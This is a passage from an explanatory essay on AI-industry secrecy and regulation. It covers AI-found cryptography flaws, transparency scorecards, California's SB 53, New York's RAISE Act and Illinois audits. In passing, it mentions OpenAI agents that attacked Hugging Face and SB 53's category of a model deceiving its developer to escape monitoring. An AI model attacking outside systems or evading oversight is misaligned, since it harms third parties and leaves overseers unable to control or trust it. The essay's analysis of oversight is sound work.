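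Publishing also let other people check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that this is easy for a complete attack like the one on HAWK, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. The AES result was a subtler improvement in speed. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but human experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

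The discoveries that became public in December were more dangerous. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On December 2, the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to newer methods. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets and ended with the government and the companies coordinating their statements.

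The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies' joint statement of December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) mentions no such request and announces no pause. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the government's new standards for resisting quantum computers. They said they had told the government promptly and were consulting it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

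This alarm led to the most secrecy, and that secrecy is also the easiest to defend. An ordinary software flaw can often be fixed with an update, but here the weakness is in the mathematics, so everyone who uses the method has to replace it, which takes many organisations years. In the meantime, a published attack would work against all of them, and also on old messages that someone has intercepted and stored.

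The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, in support of continuing the research. In an article for Fortune that week, Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies, so slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop an adversary from making them. But she also argued for careful disclosure. If others may soon find the same weaknesses, keeping them secret becomes less useful every month, and defenders need to know enough to protect themselves before others find them.

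Independent cryptographers could make up a set of keys and ask the companies to break them. A correct answer would prove that the attack works without revealing how, so careful disclosure needn't mean publishing the attack. Goldwasser helped to invent a more general version of this idea, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. The test would be harder to design if the weaknesses only make an attack faster, but not yet practical.

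Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, notes that the companies are withholding their methods. Their decision to also withhold the exact dates of the discoveries is harder to justify. The dates might help an adversary work out how capable a model has to be to find the flaws. But without them, outsiders can't check the companies' claim that they reported the flaws "promptly", which could mean within days or months.

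The companies' knowledge also gives them a head start. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the companies plan to move their own systems to new cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They know which weaknesses to worry about, so they can replace the worst-affected systems first. A hospital or small bank has only the government's general advice and has to guess how much to spend on the move.

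### Two scorecards

Individual alarms can't show whether the industry as a whole is becoming safer or more secretive. Two regular surveys are meant to measure this. Their December 2025 editions describe the companies before the alarms of 2026.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

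Some of the fall comes from changes in the survey. In 2025, the researchers revised their questions and added companies that disclose little. If ten companies kept a score of 58 and three newcomers scored 20, the average would drop to 49 without any company becoming more secretive. But Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, so the newcomers can't explain the whole fall.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on matters such as risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling much more capable systems. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored slightly higher than in July. The other five companies got a D or worse. No company scored above a D for preparing to control systems that could threaten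 humanity's existence.

Together, the two surveys seem to show that companies became more secretive while a few of the leading ones became slightly safer. That would fit the nuclear industry's record after Three Mile Island, but the surveys are too weak to establish it. The experts who grade safety rely largely on what companies publish or say in a questionnaire, so they give bad grades for good work done in secret and may give good grades for an excellent policy that the company ignores. Neither survey counts how often a company's models cause harm. The drop in transparency also came too early for the fears of 2026 to have caused it, and rivalry is a more likely cause.

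### Duties that don't depend on fear

A company that starts publishing reports out of fear may stop when the fear passes, but California, New York and Illinois now require some disclosures by law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet California's law, SB 53, and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its safety work and included practices that went beyond the law.

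The difference matters because a large developer can face a penalty under SB 53 for failing to follow its published framework. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company can still weaken its promises, but it has to do so publicly, which gives some protection against the fading caution that Haunschild and colleagues found at drug companies. Practices outside the framework don't have this protection.

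SB 53 has required developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but it defines them narrowly. The definition covers only a catastrophe that has already begun, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights that results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The false tip in Philadelphia would almost certainly not have counted. Like data breach laws, SB 53 does not require companies to report most near misses, even though other developers could learn from them before anyone is harmed.

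Much of what California collects also stays confidential. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymized summary of incidents each year. When a company removes trade secrets or security details from its published documents, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

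New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a financial news site, reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A short deadline makes it harder for a company to wait for a convenient moment, but first explanations are often wrong. OpenAI's first explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, was wrong. A report due within 72 hours should describe what the company has observed and leave the causes for later. The reports go to the state, so the public may not find out quickly.

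Deadlines like these begin only when a company learns of an incident, so a developer that never looks for incidents will have few to report, as with security breaches. Employees can correct for this if they know what the company has failed to look for and can safely tell someone.

California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally and keep the person who reported informed about what happens next. These protections don't cover telling a journalist or an outside evaluator, so they would probably not have helped Tomek Korbak if OpenAI fired him for what he told METR, as he says it did. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees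 there must rely on the state's general labour law.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. An auditor could check things that incident reports don't cover, such as how staff handled severe alerts and whether anyone searched the records of tests that appeared to go well.

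An audit doesn't make those records public. How useful it is to outsiders depends on how much of the auditor's conclusion the company has to publish, and on who chooses and pays the auditor. If developers can limit a compulsory audit as OpenAI limited METR's investigation, they will satisfy the law without the auditor examining their managers' decisions.
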